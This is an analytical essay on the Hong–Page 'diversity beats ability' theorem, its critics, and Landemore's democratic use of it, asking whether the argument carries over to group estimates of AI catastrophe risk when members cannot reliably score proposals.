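# Does the diversity-beats-ability argument apply to AI catastrophe risk? The assumption that everyone can score a proposed answer

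## How the Hong–Page model works and why it is applied to public decisions

The diversity-beats-ability argument is the claim that a group of people who approach a hard problem in different ways can do better than a group of the best individual problem solvers. It comes from a mathematical model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Political theorists have since used the model to defend democracy against rule by experts, and public bodies have cited it to support diversity policies. Whether the argument also applies to judgments about AI catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by AI) depends on the model's assumptions about the problem and the people working on it.

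In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Differences of race, gender or age matter to the argument only so far as they bring such differences in thinking. In the motivating example, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem, their scores run from 60 to 90 per cent, and it can hire either the top 20 scorers or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random 20 do better, although most employers would hire the top scorers.

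### The parts of the model

The model starts with a set X of all the answers that anyone could propose to the group. A value function V gives each answer a score, which is the same for every solver. In Hong and Page's illustration, X contains the possible designs for a gasoline engine and V measures their efficiency. The task is to find the answer with the highest score.

No solver can check every answer in X. Each has a way of encoding the problem (a "perspective") and a rule for which answers to try from the current one (a "heuristic"). One engineer might start by adjusting the fuel mixture, another by adjusting the shape of the cylinder. A solver tries the moves her heuristic allows, adopts a new answer whenever it scores higher, and stops when none does. She has then reached a local optimum, an answer she cannot improve even though a better one may exist. Her ability is the average score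 of her stopping points across all possible starting points.

Members of a group take turns. The first solver searches until she is stuck, the second starts from the answer she reached, and they continue until nobody can improve it. The group can therefore get stuck only at an answer that is a local optimum for every member. This means a mediocre solver is useful if she can improve an answer where the others are stuck, while a second copy of the best solver adds nothing because he gets stuck in the same places.

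Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with four candidate answers and three solvers:

| Starting answer | Score | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average score reached | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

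Solver 1 is the best individual. Starting from a, he gets to b and gets stuck, as would a second solver identical to him. Solver 2 can move the group from b to c, and solver 1 can then move it from c to d, the best answer. Together, solvers 1 and 2 reach d from every starting point. Solvers 2 and 3 reach d only if they start there, but even they average 13/16 as a pair, more than solver 1 averages alone.

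### The theorem

For the theorem, Hong and Page describe each solver by a function φ, where φ(x) is the answer at which she stops if she starts from x. She never makes the answer worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and searching again from her own stopping point gets her nowhere, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Exactly one answer, x*, has the top score of 1. They then make three assumptions about the pool of solvers:

- Difficulty: every solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
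- Diversity: for every answer other than x*, the pool contains at least one solver who does not stop there.
- Uniqueness: one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem compares two teams of the same size, N₁. The first is drawn at random from the pool of solvers, with repeats allowed. The second is the best N₁ solvers from a separate, larger draw of N solvers. With probability one, there are values of N₁ and N for which the random team outscores the selected team.

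Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest solver in the pool. By the diversity assumption, the chance that a randomly drawn solver is stuck at a given wrong answer is at most 1 − m. The chance that all N₁ members of a random team are stuck there is at most (1 − m)^N₁, and the chance that they share any wrong stopping point is at most that number times the number of answers in X. This bound goes to zero as the team grows, so a large enough random team finds x*. For the selected team, once N is large enough, the draw contains at least N₁ copies of the single best solver, so the N₁ best are all copies of that solver. Together they do exactly as well as one copy alone, and by the difficulty assumption that solver sometimes fails. Hong and Page point out that the copies are identical only because X is kept finite. In their general version, the best solvers become only similar.

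Page later put the conditions into words, and most people who use the theorem know it in this form. Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, lists four. The problem must be hard, because an easy one doesn't need a group. The solvers must all be reasonably capable, so that the answers they get stuck on are not too bad. They must be diverse enough that the best answer is the only one at which all of them would stop. The team must have more than a handful of people, drawn from a large pool. When the pool is large, the top performers resemble each other, and when the team is a fair size, a randomly drawn one can be varied. Hong and Page add that the team can't be too large, because a team of the best performers would then have to include lower-ranked people and would become more diverse itself.

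### The experiment on a ring

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but Hong and Page's paper starts with a computer simulation of teams of ordinary size, then uses the theorem to explain the logic behind the results. Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. For example, on a smaller ring of 200 points, a solver with the list (1, 4, 11) who starts at point 194 first checks point 195. If its value is no higher, she checks point 198. If that value is higher, she moves there and checks the point 11 steps on, which is point 9 because the ring wraps around. She stops when none of her three steps leads to a higher value.

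Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by average score, then compared a relay team of the ten best with a relay team of ten chosen at random. In one representative run the individual scores lay close together, from 84.3 for the worst solver to 87.3 for the best. The ten best averaged 87.1 as individuals and the ten random ones 85.6. As teams they scored 93.2 and 94.7, so the order reversed. The averages over 50 runs were:

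| Team size and largest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team scores higher in each row. Its lead is smaller when the teams grow to 20 and larger when a wider choice of steps allows more variety. The lead is only one to three points on a scale of 100, and both kinds of team gain far more than that from working together.

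### What the critics object to

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, disputed the theorem, which Page had called no more open to dispute than 1 + 1 = 2. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. If two answers have equal scores, one solver can move the group from the first to the second and another can move it back, which satisfies the diversity assumption without improving anything. The proof therefore needs V to be one-to-one, with no two answers sharing a score. With that condition added, she argued, the theorem is trivial because the assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool together always succeeds, that the best solver sometimes fails, and that copies of that solver add nothing. She illustrated this with a die that has one solver on each face. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce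 all six solvers, while the best fifty of 10,000 rolls will all be copies of the same solver, but no employer chooses from a pool with so many duplicates. Romaniega adds that the theorem can also fail when two solvers tie for best, and he proves a version without clones or probability in a few lines.

The defenders, among whom Romaniega names Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019), have concentrated on the simulation. According to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), Singer attributes the result to diverse groups generating and considering a wider range of solutions. Thompson had objected that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, not diversity, because teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random team. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) built maximally diverse teams by repeating as few step sizes as possible,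 and these teams beat random ones at every setting. The two findings are probably compatible, because Hong and Page's diversity score counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, so a team can get the maximum score while trying rather few distinct steps. The critics have the stronger case on the theorem itself, at least about its use. Even Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), who accept the proof, find no responsible way in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* to get from a result about the limit to a choice between two actual teams.

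In the simulations, the result depends on the shape of the problem. On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one point tells a solver nothing about the next, so skill can help only a little. Grim and colleagues found that a solver's score on one random ring correlated at only 0.16 with its score on another. They then smoothed the ring by scattering random values at intervals and filling in slopes between them. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89, suggesting that the best solvers now had a transferable skill. From a smoothing factor of 4 (random values about four points apart), the team of the best solvers beat the random team, though by very little. Random teams won again when solvers had a larger range of steps to choose from. When all members searched at once from the best answer so far instead of taking turns, teams that mixed top scorers with random solvers did better than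 teams of either kind alone. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half of the runs of the original set-up, the ten random solvers had all twelve possible steps between them, so they could try everything. When they built a rising "stairway" of values into the ring, the best solvers won if teams were small and the stairway needed few kinds of step, while random teams had a slight edge if teams were large and the stairway needed many. A team's organiser would therefore need to know a good deal about the problem to predict when diversity will beat ability.

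### From problem solving to democracy

The slogan that diversity beats ability has spread more widely than its qualifications. Grim and colleagues give examples of where the result has appeared: a presentation to NASA, a proposed diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a brief to the US Supreme Court in a 2016 case on university admissions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took the result as support for the view that democracy solves problems better than technocracy does.

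Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has made the most use of the Hong–Page model. She starts from the premise that solving problems is an essential part of deliberation among citizens and legislators. If so, the quality of their decisions depends on how differently they think as well as how clever each of them is. Including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking, so Landemore extends "diversity trumps ability" to "numbers trump ability". Above some threshold of competence, and other things being equal, a larger and more inclusive group will be smarter even if the newcomers lower the average ability. A whole nation cannot deliberate in one room, so she asks which way of choosing an assembly keeps the most variety. Elections favour the educated, the rich and a certain type of personality. Quotas require knowing in advance which differences will matter, which is impossible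 when the problems of the next few years are still unknown. A lottery doesn't require that knowledge, and it reproduces the variety of the population on a small scale.

She illustrates Hong and Page's relay with three French deputies who must choose a city for a pilot programme. The first proposes Marseille, which is worth 7 out of 10. The second answers that Paris (8) is better, and the first has to agree. The third objects that Paris is expensive and suggests Grenoble (9), which reminds the first of Caen (10), which he knew about but had not thought to mention.

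Landemore's other example is a real case from Wooster Square, a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. The police parked a car nearby, and the muggings moved to the hours when it was away. Someone then suggested lighting the bridge, but a city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult. Another resident suggested solar lamps, the city's accountant said there was no money for them, and someone else suggested using federal stimulus funds. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 Landemore knew of no further mugging there. She presents this as non-experts outdoing the police, who were the experts. But the technician and the accountant were experts too, and their knowledge shaped the plan, so the case may be better evidence for mixed groups than for replacing experts.

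Landemore calls the argument a priori, grants that much of politics is bargaining between interests, and assumes that the group shares a goal, as the residents of Wooster Square did. She answers the worry that ordinary citizens fall below the threshold of competence by citing the record of citizens' assemblies, such as the one that drafted an electoral reform for British Columbia in 2004. Berger, Singer and colleagues object in *Diversität und Demokratie* that the "best-performing agents" of the original model are not experts. If so, a random team's success against them is not an argument against government by experts.

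Even if the argument works for bridges and pilot programmes, it may not carry over to judging how likely an AI catastrophe is. It is natural to try it on the dangers of AI because the problem is hard, the most prominent specialists may well think alike, and a panel drawn from many fields and walks of life would bring in approaches that they lack. But a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent is offering an estimate, not a design or a plan, and Landemore leaves prediction out of her argument because Hong and Page have a separate result for it. In every simulation, on smooth and rough rings alike, a solver who lands on a new point also learns its value immediately.

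## What the common value function assumes

In Hong and Page's ring model, every solver can use a common value function, V, to score any answer without error. V involves several separate assumptions about the problem and the people working on it, and a real group can meet some of these assumptions but not others.

### Four premises in one symbol

Romaniega makes the claims easier to see by first giving each solver a value function of her own, and only then adding the assumption that all these functions are the same. Written out, the premises are:

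- A standard: every candidate answer has a score, which ranks the answers from worst to best.
- Agreement: every solver uses this standard and no other.
- No stepping down: whatever answer x a solver starts from, she stops at one that scores at least as high, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x).
- Staying at the top: a solver who starts from the best answer, x*, stays there, so φ(x*) = x*.

If x* is the only answer with the top score of 1, we don't need to assume separately that a solver who starts there stays there. She never moves to a lower-scoring answer, and every other answer scores less than 1, so she stops at x*. If two answers tied for the top score, she could move from one to the other without lowering her score.

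Agreement and the ban on stepping down are more independent than they look, because agreement concerns what people want from an answer and the ban concerns whether they replace it with a worse one. Two engineers may both care only about efficiency, and one of them may still replace a good design with a worse one because she misread a test. A manufacturer who wants only cheap engines still obeys the ban if the cheaper design always happens to be the more efficient one. Once there is a standard for judging answers, the proof uses only the ban. Agreement helps explain why people would obey it, but they also have to be able to tell which answer is better.

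### One solver who ranks the answers differently

Romaniega illustrates the premises with four candidate answers, a to d. Solvers 1 and 2 together move from a, which scores 1/4, through b (1/2) and c (3/4) to d (1), where both stay. The general proof works the same way. At every answer except the best one, x*, someone in the pool moves to a different answer. Nobody moves to a lower-scoring answer and no two answers have the same score, so each move raises the score. The number of answers is finite, so the moves must end, and they can end only at x*.

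Now suppose that solver 2 ranks c above d, giving c a score of 1 and d a score of 3/4, while her other scores stay the same. From a, the group gets to d as before, but she then moves it back to c. Solver 1 returns it to d, she returns it to c, and the relay never stops. The relay ends only at an answer that no member would leave, and these two solvers no longer have such an answer. Yet neither solver has made the answer worse by their own scores.

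The disagreement also affects who counts as the best solver, since a solver's ability is the average score of her stopping points:

| | Average by the original scores | Average by solver 2's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Solver 2 | 5/8 | 13/16 |
| Solver 3 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 ranks best of the three and solver 2 worst under the original scores, but solver 2's scores reverse that order. Comparing a diverse team with a team of the best solvers therefore requires choosing a set of scores before picking the teams.

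Real groups eventually stop arguing. In a version of the model that allows disagreement, Romaniega adds a rule that ends the discussion when one member reverses another's move. The group then keeps the answer it had before the two moves. Under this rule, solvers 1 and 2 end at c if they start from a, b or c, and at d only if they start there. Their average by the original scores is 13/16, down from 1 when they agreed but still above the 3/4 that solver 1 averages alone. How much a dissenter lowers the group's average therefore depends partly on how the group ends its arguments.

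### Where the judging takes place

The proof doesn't require every member to be able to evaluate any proposal. Formally, a solver is just a list of stopping points, one for each answer she might start from, and she never judges anyone else's idea. A solver who never moved from any answer would satisfy the rule against moving to a worse answer, even if she couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. In the original four-answer example, solver 3 stays put at both c and d. Staying at d doesn't show that she knows it is the best answer, since she may have run out of ideas. When the whole group stops at d, the members agree only in the sense that none of them has anything else to try.

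But the ban applies at every answer in X, including answers that a solver gets from a colleague and would never have thought of herself. To be of any use, she has to move sometimes, and each move has to be to a better answer than the one she received. She therefore needs the score of the answer she starts from and the score of each answer she tries. Hong and Page put this judging into the rule each solver follows when working alone. It is easy to overlook because, as a group, the solvers only pass answers along.

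In a real discussion, a proposal usually becomes the group's answer only if other members judge it to be better and accept it. In Landemore's example of three French deputies, the first has to agree that Paris is better than Marseille, whereas in the relay nobody would ask him. The reader sees a score beside each city, but the deputies have only reasons to do with cost, size and pollution, and they must all weigh these in a way that puts the cities in the same order. Applying the theorem to deliberation therefore requires that everyone can evaluate any proposal, which is a stronger premise than the theorem needs.

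### Who saw the premise

Landemore states this assumption explicitly before she lists the theorem's four conditions. She assumes that people can evaluate any proposed solution accurately and with little effort. She says this amounts to assuming an "oracle", a machine, person or inner intuition that gives the group the value of each solution. She compares the obviousness of some solutions in a discussion to what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the unforced force of the better argument.

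She returns to the point when she explains the diversity condition, under which the best answer is the only one where everybody stops. She writes that the participants think very differently, but that the best answer "must be obvious to them all" once somebody makes them think of it. This requires them to recognize the best answer, while the formal condition requires only that nobody moves away from it. She then calls the four conditions fairly reasonable, but that defense doesn't cover the oracle, which isn't one of the four.

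The premise is even harder to find in Page's popular statement of the theorem, from which Landemore took her list. Romaniega points out that Page's four conditions omit the requirement that solvers never replace an answer with a worse one. The closest is the "Calculus Condition", which Page explains as meaning that all the problem solvers are smart. Formally, it requires only that someone could write down each solver's local optima in a list. Romaniega imagines a solver who replaces every answer with the worst one in X. Her list has a single entry, so she meets the condition, although no solver could be less able. Landemore's version, that the members must be "not too dumb" and their local optima not too low, excludes this solver. But it still allows someone who usually improves the answer and occasionally makes it worse, which the theorem rules out.

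In *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, Benson (2021) centres his criticism on this premise. He argues that Landemore's use of the theorem underestimates the complexity of political problems because it relies on an "oracle assumption", and he develops a model of deliberation without one. If a problem is complex enough, people who want exactly the same thing may still be unable to tell which of two policies would bring it about. This differs from the usual complaint that citizens want different things.

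Landemore and Benson thus agree on what the argument assumes but disagree on whether politics comes close enough to meeting the assumption. Landemore's examples suggest that she thinks it often does, at least when people deliberate under good conditions. She says she chose the muggings in New Haven partly because the standard of a correct answer is more intuitive there than for an economic crisis or a health care reform. The case therefore illustrates the theorem well but is weaker evidence about politics in general, since legislatures also have to deal with economic crises and health care reforms.

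### Whether the premise is a harmless idealisation

Romaniega also recognises this premise but sets it aside. He writes that critics could object that solvers don't share the same idea of the problem or can't recognise the solution. He grants that such objections may be sound, but says that they apply to every model and that a defender can always appeal to ideal conditions, as a physicist does when assuming a system has no friction. He therefore focuses on the technical assumptions, such as the ban on ties and the supply of clones.

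For some problems, assuming that people read V perfectly is about as harmless as assuming that a steel ball rolls without friction. An engineer who tests two engines on a bench measures each one's efficiency with a small error. She will seldom prefer the worse engine, and when she does, the two will usually be so close in efficiency that the mistake matters little.

In general, though, the comparison makes the premise look less important than it is. Friction slows a ball that would roll down the slope anyway. In the relay, the group climbs only because no one may step down, which is also why an extra member can never do harm. Landemore relies on this last point in a 2021 debate with Jason Brennan, who defends giving more power to the knowledgeable. She argues, in a passage that Romaniega quotes, that there is no reason to exclude anyone, because one more uninformed voice will at most delay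 the conclusion. That is true if the group can tell that the uninformed proposal is worse. Otherwise a newcomer can lead the group away from the best answer, as solver 2 did when she moved it from d to c.

A physicist can also measure friction and work out how far a real ball will depart from the ideal one. Romaniega doubts that anyone can do the same for V, and gives the example of a criminal jury. The right verdict scores 1, but the theorem also depends on the scores of the wrong ones. If the defendant is innocent, it is unclear how to score convicting him on one combination of charges as opposed to another. Finding out how each juror ranks the options would be easier, but the theorem requires the common function, which nobody can observe. This weakens Romaniega's own defence, because without some idea of V nobody can tell how far a real jury is from the ideal one.

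A better defence would relax the assumption and check whether the result still holds. Landemore and Sakai move some way towards this in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*. They reject the charge that the theorem is trivial, but accept that an argument resting on a single model is vulnerable to that model's assumptions and artefacts, so they want to test the claim across many versions of the model. This would answer the objection about V only if solvers could misread the scores in some of those versions. The simulations by Grim and colleagues and by Reijula and Kuorikoski changed the shape of the problem or how the team worked, but every solver still read the scores correctly.

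One of Romaniega's objections to Landemore is weaker if the model is an idealisation. He shows that under the theorem's conditions a large enough random group always ends at the best answer, with no dissent. Landemore writes elsewhere that deliberation rarely produces unanimity. Romaniega calls this a contradiction, because if she rejects a consequence of the theorem, she must reject one of its assumptions. But someone who uses an idealised model can admit that real discussions fall short of it. Landemore still needs to explain how much of the benefit remains when people end up disagreeing.

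### Different values and different judgments

Solver 2's move from d to c could have two explanations. She may understand both answers and prefer c because she cares about something that solver 1 doesn't. Or she may want the same thing as solver 1 and wrongly believe that c provides more of it. The moves are the same in both cases, so the relay breaks down in the same way, but the remedies differ. Better evidence may correct a mistaken belief, but it won't change what somebody cares about. If the solvers' values conflict, they can settle the conflict by agreeing on how to weigh safety against cost, though that won't show which of two policies is safer.

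Most of the philosophical criticism concerns values. Romaniega suggests that a common V limits the theorem to technical problems, where differences in values may not matter much. In politics such differences are unavoidable. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reasonable pluralism, meaning that reasonable people hold different views of what makes a good life. Gerald Gaus argued that they also hold different views of justice, and that we have no reason to expect them to converge on the same proposal.

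In Romaniega's translation, Rawls's citizens have different value functions but all rank the same answer highest, while Gaus's citizens disagree about the highest answer too. Neither group has a common V, but this disrupts the relay more in Gaus's case. If all members rank d highest, none of them will leave it once the group reaches it. They may still disagree on the way, and two members who rank b and c in opposite orders can move the group back and forth between them until a third takes a turn at c and moves it to d. If members disagree about the highest answer, there is no answer that every member is sure to keep, as the example of solvers 1 and 2 shows.

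The objection matters more when the claim for democracy is broader. *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) quotes Landemore's thesis that a democratic procedure is likely to be better than any non-democratic one, and notes that her case rests heavily on Hong and Page's studies. A claim about all of politics has to cover decisions where the parties want incompatible things.

Landemore's first reply is to limit the claim. Including more people makes a group smarter if other things, including the diversity of values, are equal. She says that a diversity of end goals would have harmed the work of the neighbours in New Haven. They might still have found a solution, but they would first have needed a "meta-consensus", her term for agreement on whether to judge proposals by their cost, their effectiveness or some trade-off between the two. So the deliberation she describes can start only after the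 group has settled on a V, and the theorem doesn't explain how a group does that.

One objection, which she associates with Chantal Mouffe, is that politics is mostly a struggle between interests and world views. She replies that her argument matters even if politics isn't all problem solving. The share of problem solving varies, and she suggests that the adversarial American Congress and the consensus-seeking parliaments of Scandinavia may be at opposite ends of the range. She adds that even people who see politics as conflict must assume some area of rational agreement, because without it there would be only war.

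She also argues that deliberation can turn a conflict into a solvable problem. In her example, which goes back to the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, one person in a library wants the window open for fresh air and another wants it shut to avoid a draught. If the only choice is open or shut, one of them must lose. If they ask instead what temperature would suit them both and whether they can have it without a draught, they may think of opening a window in the next room.

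In the model's terms, the two readers have replaced their two value functions with one that gives a high score to whatever both find acceptable. They have also added a candidate answer that wasn't in X when they started. The example works because there happens to be a window in the next room, and because each reader can tell at once whether she is comfortable. Landemore grants that not every conflict can become a shared problem, that politics sometimes means arbitrating between equally legitimate claims, and that different tasks may call for different kinds of assembly.

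In her last reply, she cites Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads briefing material, questions experts and talks in small groups. These have gone well even among people with deeply different values, such as Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland in 2007. This is good evidence that such people can hold a useful discussion. But it doesn't show that they came to rank the proposals by one standard, and people can become better informed without doing so.

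Together these replies make a reasonable defence of the limited claim that differences in thinking may help a group that shares a goal or can agree on one. But agreeing on a goal doesn't stop people from misjudging which proposals will achieve it. In New Haven everyone wanted fewer muggings, but they learned that the police car was a poor answer only after trying it. The proposal to light the bridge then struck everyone at the meeting as much better, but they couldn't score it there, because its effect on crime would show only months later. Landemore herself writes that only the long-term crime figures could confirm that it was better, although she thinks it was obviously the best of the options so far.

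Two people can fully agree that human extinction would be a catastrophe while one puts the chance that AI causes it at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Each understands what the other wants, and bargaining over values would not show them which estimate is closer to the truth. Landemore notes that when a group has to choose among existing solutions and nobody knows how good each one is, problem solving becomes more like prediction.

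## What remains of the advantage when proposals are misjudged

A group that sometimes misjudges proposals may still gain from hearing more of them. Each new approach raises the chance that someone proposes the right answer, but it can also add a wrong answer that the group could mistake for the right one. Simple arithmetic shows how good a group's judgment has to be before more approaches help much.

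### A knockout among 64 answers

In an example invented for this report, a problem has 64 possible approaches, only one of which leads to the correct answer. A group has n members, each with a different approach chosen at random from the 64. The probability that someone in the group has the correct answer is therefore n/64.

The group compares the answers in pairs, as in a tennis tournament. It keeps the one it prefers from each pair and continues until one answer is left. Let q be the probability that the group prefers the correct answer when it meets a wrong one. A group of 8 needs three rounds and a group of 64 needs six, or log₂ n in general. The correct answer has to win every round, so the probability that the group ends with it is

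(n/64) × q^(log₂ n).

Doubling the group doubles the chance that it has the correct answer but adds one more round in which to lose it. Each doubling therefore multiplies the chance of success by 2q.

| Group size | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.047 | 0.016 |

When q is 1, the group never misjudges a pair, as in Hong and Page's model, and a group with all 64 approaches always succeeds. When q is 0.9, the same group always has the correct answer among its proposals but rejects it almost half the time. When q is 0.6, it succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time. When q is 0.5, the group judges each pair no better than a coin toss would, and its chance of success is 1/64 whatever its size. Below 0.5, which could happen if the correct answer sounds strange to most people,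 adding members lowers the chance of success. At q = 0.4, the group of 64 succeeds about a quarter as often as one person picked at random.

A group of 8 with q = 0.9 succeeds almost twice as often as a group of 64 with q = 0.6. The larger group matches the smaller one only when its q reaches about 0.67. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore get better results by spending it on testing proposals than on inviting more people.

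How well a diverse group must recognise the correct answer also depends on how good the expert it competes with is. If one expert working alone finds the correct answer 10 per cent of the time, the group of 64 beats her if its q is above 0.68. If she finds it 30 per cent of the time, the group needs a q above 0.82.

In the example, unlike in real groups, all wrong answers are equally wrong and nobody can improve on anybody else's. In Hong and Page's relay, a group that misses the best answer may still reach a good one, so the knockout understates what a group can gain from working together. But real members often share an approach, which makes each doubling worth less. The errors in the example are also independent of each other, while in practice one attractive wrong answer might beat the correct one every time they meet.

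The assumption that q stays the same as the group grows is probably the most important. If 63 people vote on a pair, and each is right 60 per cent of the time independently of the others, the majority is right about 95 per cent of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem describes this effect. A large group could then judge much better than any of its members. But people who have had the same training or read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote among them corrects much less.

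A knockout is also an unusually lenient way to compare answers, because with 64 entries the correct one has to win only six times. If members instead speak in turn and each new answer challenges the group's current one, a correct answer that comes early has to survive every later challenge. This procedure is closer to Hong and Page's relay. With q = 0.9 and a random order of speakers, a group of 32 succeeds with probability 0.136 and a group of 64 with probability 0.140. The 32 extra members add almost nothing to the chance of success, although they bring half of the larger group's approaches.

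### When a mistake helps the search

Economists and management scholars who model how firms search for better products and methods have studied imperfect evaluation more directly. In *Two Faces of Search*, Knudsen and Levinthal (2007) start from the claims that people with limited rationality have to construct their options, rather than choose from a complete list, and that they evaluate those options imperfectly. Modellers had taken up the first claim and largely ignored the second, so Knudsen and Levinthal modelled individuals who evaluate imperfectly and explored how different organisations of such people reach decisions.

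Hovhannisian had a similar complaint about models of technological change, in which the searcher is both short-sighted and perfect. The description also fits Hong and Page's solvers.

In the book chapter *Selection*, Levinthal distinguishes two ways of judging whether an option is satisfactory. "Online" evaluation requires trying the option, while "offline" evaluation relies on thinking about it. A manager who reads a plan for a new production process may see at once that it won't work. If it passes that check, she still doesn't know how the workforce will respond to it or how reliable it will be. Many methods lie between pure thought and full adoption. A firm can try the process in one plant or on one shift, and an aircraft maker can test a prototype in a wind tunnel or on a computer. In the knockout, q depends partly on what kind of test the group can run.

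Baumann and Martignoni (2011), in *Evaluating the New*, simulated a firm that misjudges new options before trying them. The firm makes eight yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to widen its range of products, which gives 256 possible combinations. In the main version, the payoff from each decision depends on five of the others, so there are many local optima. In each period the firm considers reversing one decision, picked at random. It perceives the value of the new combination as the true value plus a constant bias, α, which is positive if the firm overrates new options and negative if it underrates them. If it adopts the new combination, it immediately learns its true value.

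The simulation covered 5,000 random landscapes. After five periods, the unbiased firms were ahead, and overrating new options hurt performance about as much as underrating them. After 500 periods, firms that slightly overrated new options had overtaken the unbiased ones. An unbiased firm moves only uphill, so it stays on the first peak it reaches. A slightly biased firm sometimes moves to a worse combination by mistake, and from there it may reach a higher peak. With too much bias (α above about 0.1), firms kept leaving good combinations for worse ones and their performance fell steeply.

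The benefit appeared only under certain conditions. Unbiased firms did best when the decisions didn't affect each other, because there were then no local optima to escape. They also did best when the landscape changed every ten periods, because biased firms had no time to benefit from their detours. Baumann and Martignoni then added a random error to the bias, drawn afresh in each period. The best achievable performance stayed between 94 and 96 per cent of the maximum whatever the size of the error, but the bias that achieved it changed. With large random errors, the ideal firm might underrate new options, since the errors already made it explore enough.

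These results are encouraging for people who judge imperfectly, but they depend on feedback. Once a firm adopts a bad option that it mistook for a good one, it learns the option's true value and can start improving again. Even with this feedback, slightly biased firms were more likely to fail than unbiased ones if the weakest firms went out of business after 20 periods, although the biased firms would have done better in the long run.

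A diverse group also has less reason to make mistakes on purpose, because its members can already move each other off local optima without misjudging anything. Baumann and Martignoni found something similar for a single firm. The ideal amount of bias was smaller when the firm could change two or three decisions at once, and they conclude that the more broadly a firm searches, the more objectively it should evaluate what it finds. If this carries over to groups, those with the most varied approaches need accurate judgment the most.

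Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, studied errors in a team. Each agent has a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no elements and can see the solutions of its neighbours in a network. It copies the best of these if that is better than its own, and otherwise tries a small change to its own. They made the agents less efficient in two ways. Some agents copied a neighbour only if the neighbour's solution was better by a set margin. In other runs, copying was unreliable, so agents accidentally kept some elements of their old solutions. On complex problems, both changes led the team to better final solutions but took more time and resources. On simple problems, a moderate amount of unreliable copying saved time and resources.

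This happens because a team that copies too well soon agrees on one solution and stops looking. Reluctance to copy and unreliable copying both keep different solutions in use for longer. The philosopher Jingyi Wu gets a similar effect without copying errors by having agents adopt any solution better than their own instead of the best one they can see. She adds that this works only if they don't learn from each other too often.

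Even when agents in Boroomand and Smaldino's model copy a solution badly, they have access to the correct scores and can find a better solution later. Boroomand and Smaldino point out that in most models of collective problem solving, individuals can easily tell how good a solution is. Their results therefore support slower agreement in groups that can score proposals, but we can't infer from them how a group would do if its members regularly preferred worse proposals and never found out.

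Misjudgment can also systematically favor the wrong kind of proposal. Levinthal describes his 2007 study with Posen, in which some firms first perfect one part of a project, such as the technology, while others develop the technology, manufacturing and marketing together. Firms that concentrate on one part improve quickly and are more likely to survive an early review, but their early results predict the whole project's outcome less well. Among the survivors, the firms that developed everything together do better on average, even though they would do worse on average without a review. A committee that judges unfinished proposals could make the same mistake repeatedly, and more proposals would only give it more chances to do so.

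### Benson's alternative to the oracle

Benson objects to Landemore's assumption that a group can reliably identify the better solution, but he still thinks that diversity helps with complex problems. He instead uses a model based on diminishing returns to each "cognitive type", or way of thinking. Each additional person of the same type adds less to the group than the one before.

Suppose the first economist on a panel improves its decision by 8 points, the second by 4, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1. The first sociologist improves it by 6 points and the second by 3. Four economists add 15 points, while two economists and two sociologists add 21. The mixed panel does better even though the first and second economists each add more than the corresponding sociologist. Nobody has to recognise the single best proposal for this to work.

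This is a weaker and more realistic demand than Landemore's oracle. People who can't tell which of two economic policies is better may still learn from a sociologist that both would be hard to enforce. But the example's arithmetic depends on each person's contribution helping on balance, so the panel still needs some judgment even without an oracle. If it can't tell useful advice from misleading advice, some contributions could be negative, and a larger or more varied panel might then do worse.

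Benson uses his model to defend deliberation among randomly selected citizens. He argues that random selection makes better use of diversity than elections or epistocracy (rule by the most knowledgeable) do. He and Landemore agree about how to choose an assembly, but not about how much this proves. Benson concludes that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation is better than every non-democratic alternative, so he thinks a purely epistemic argument for deliberative democracy, one based only on the quality of its decisions, is not enough.

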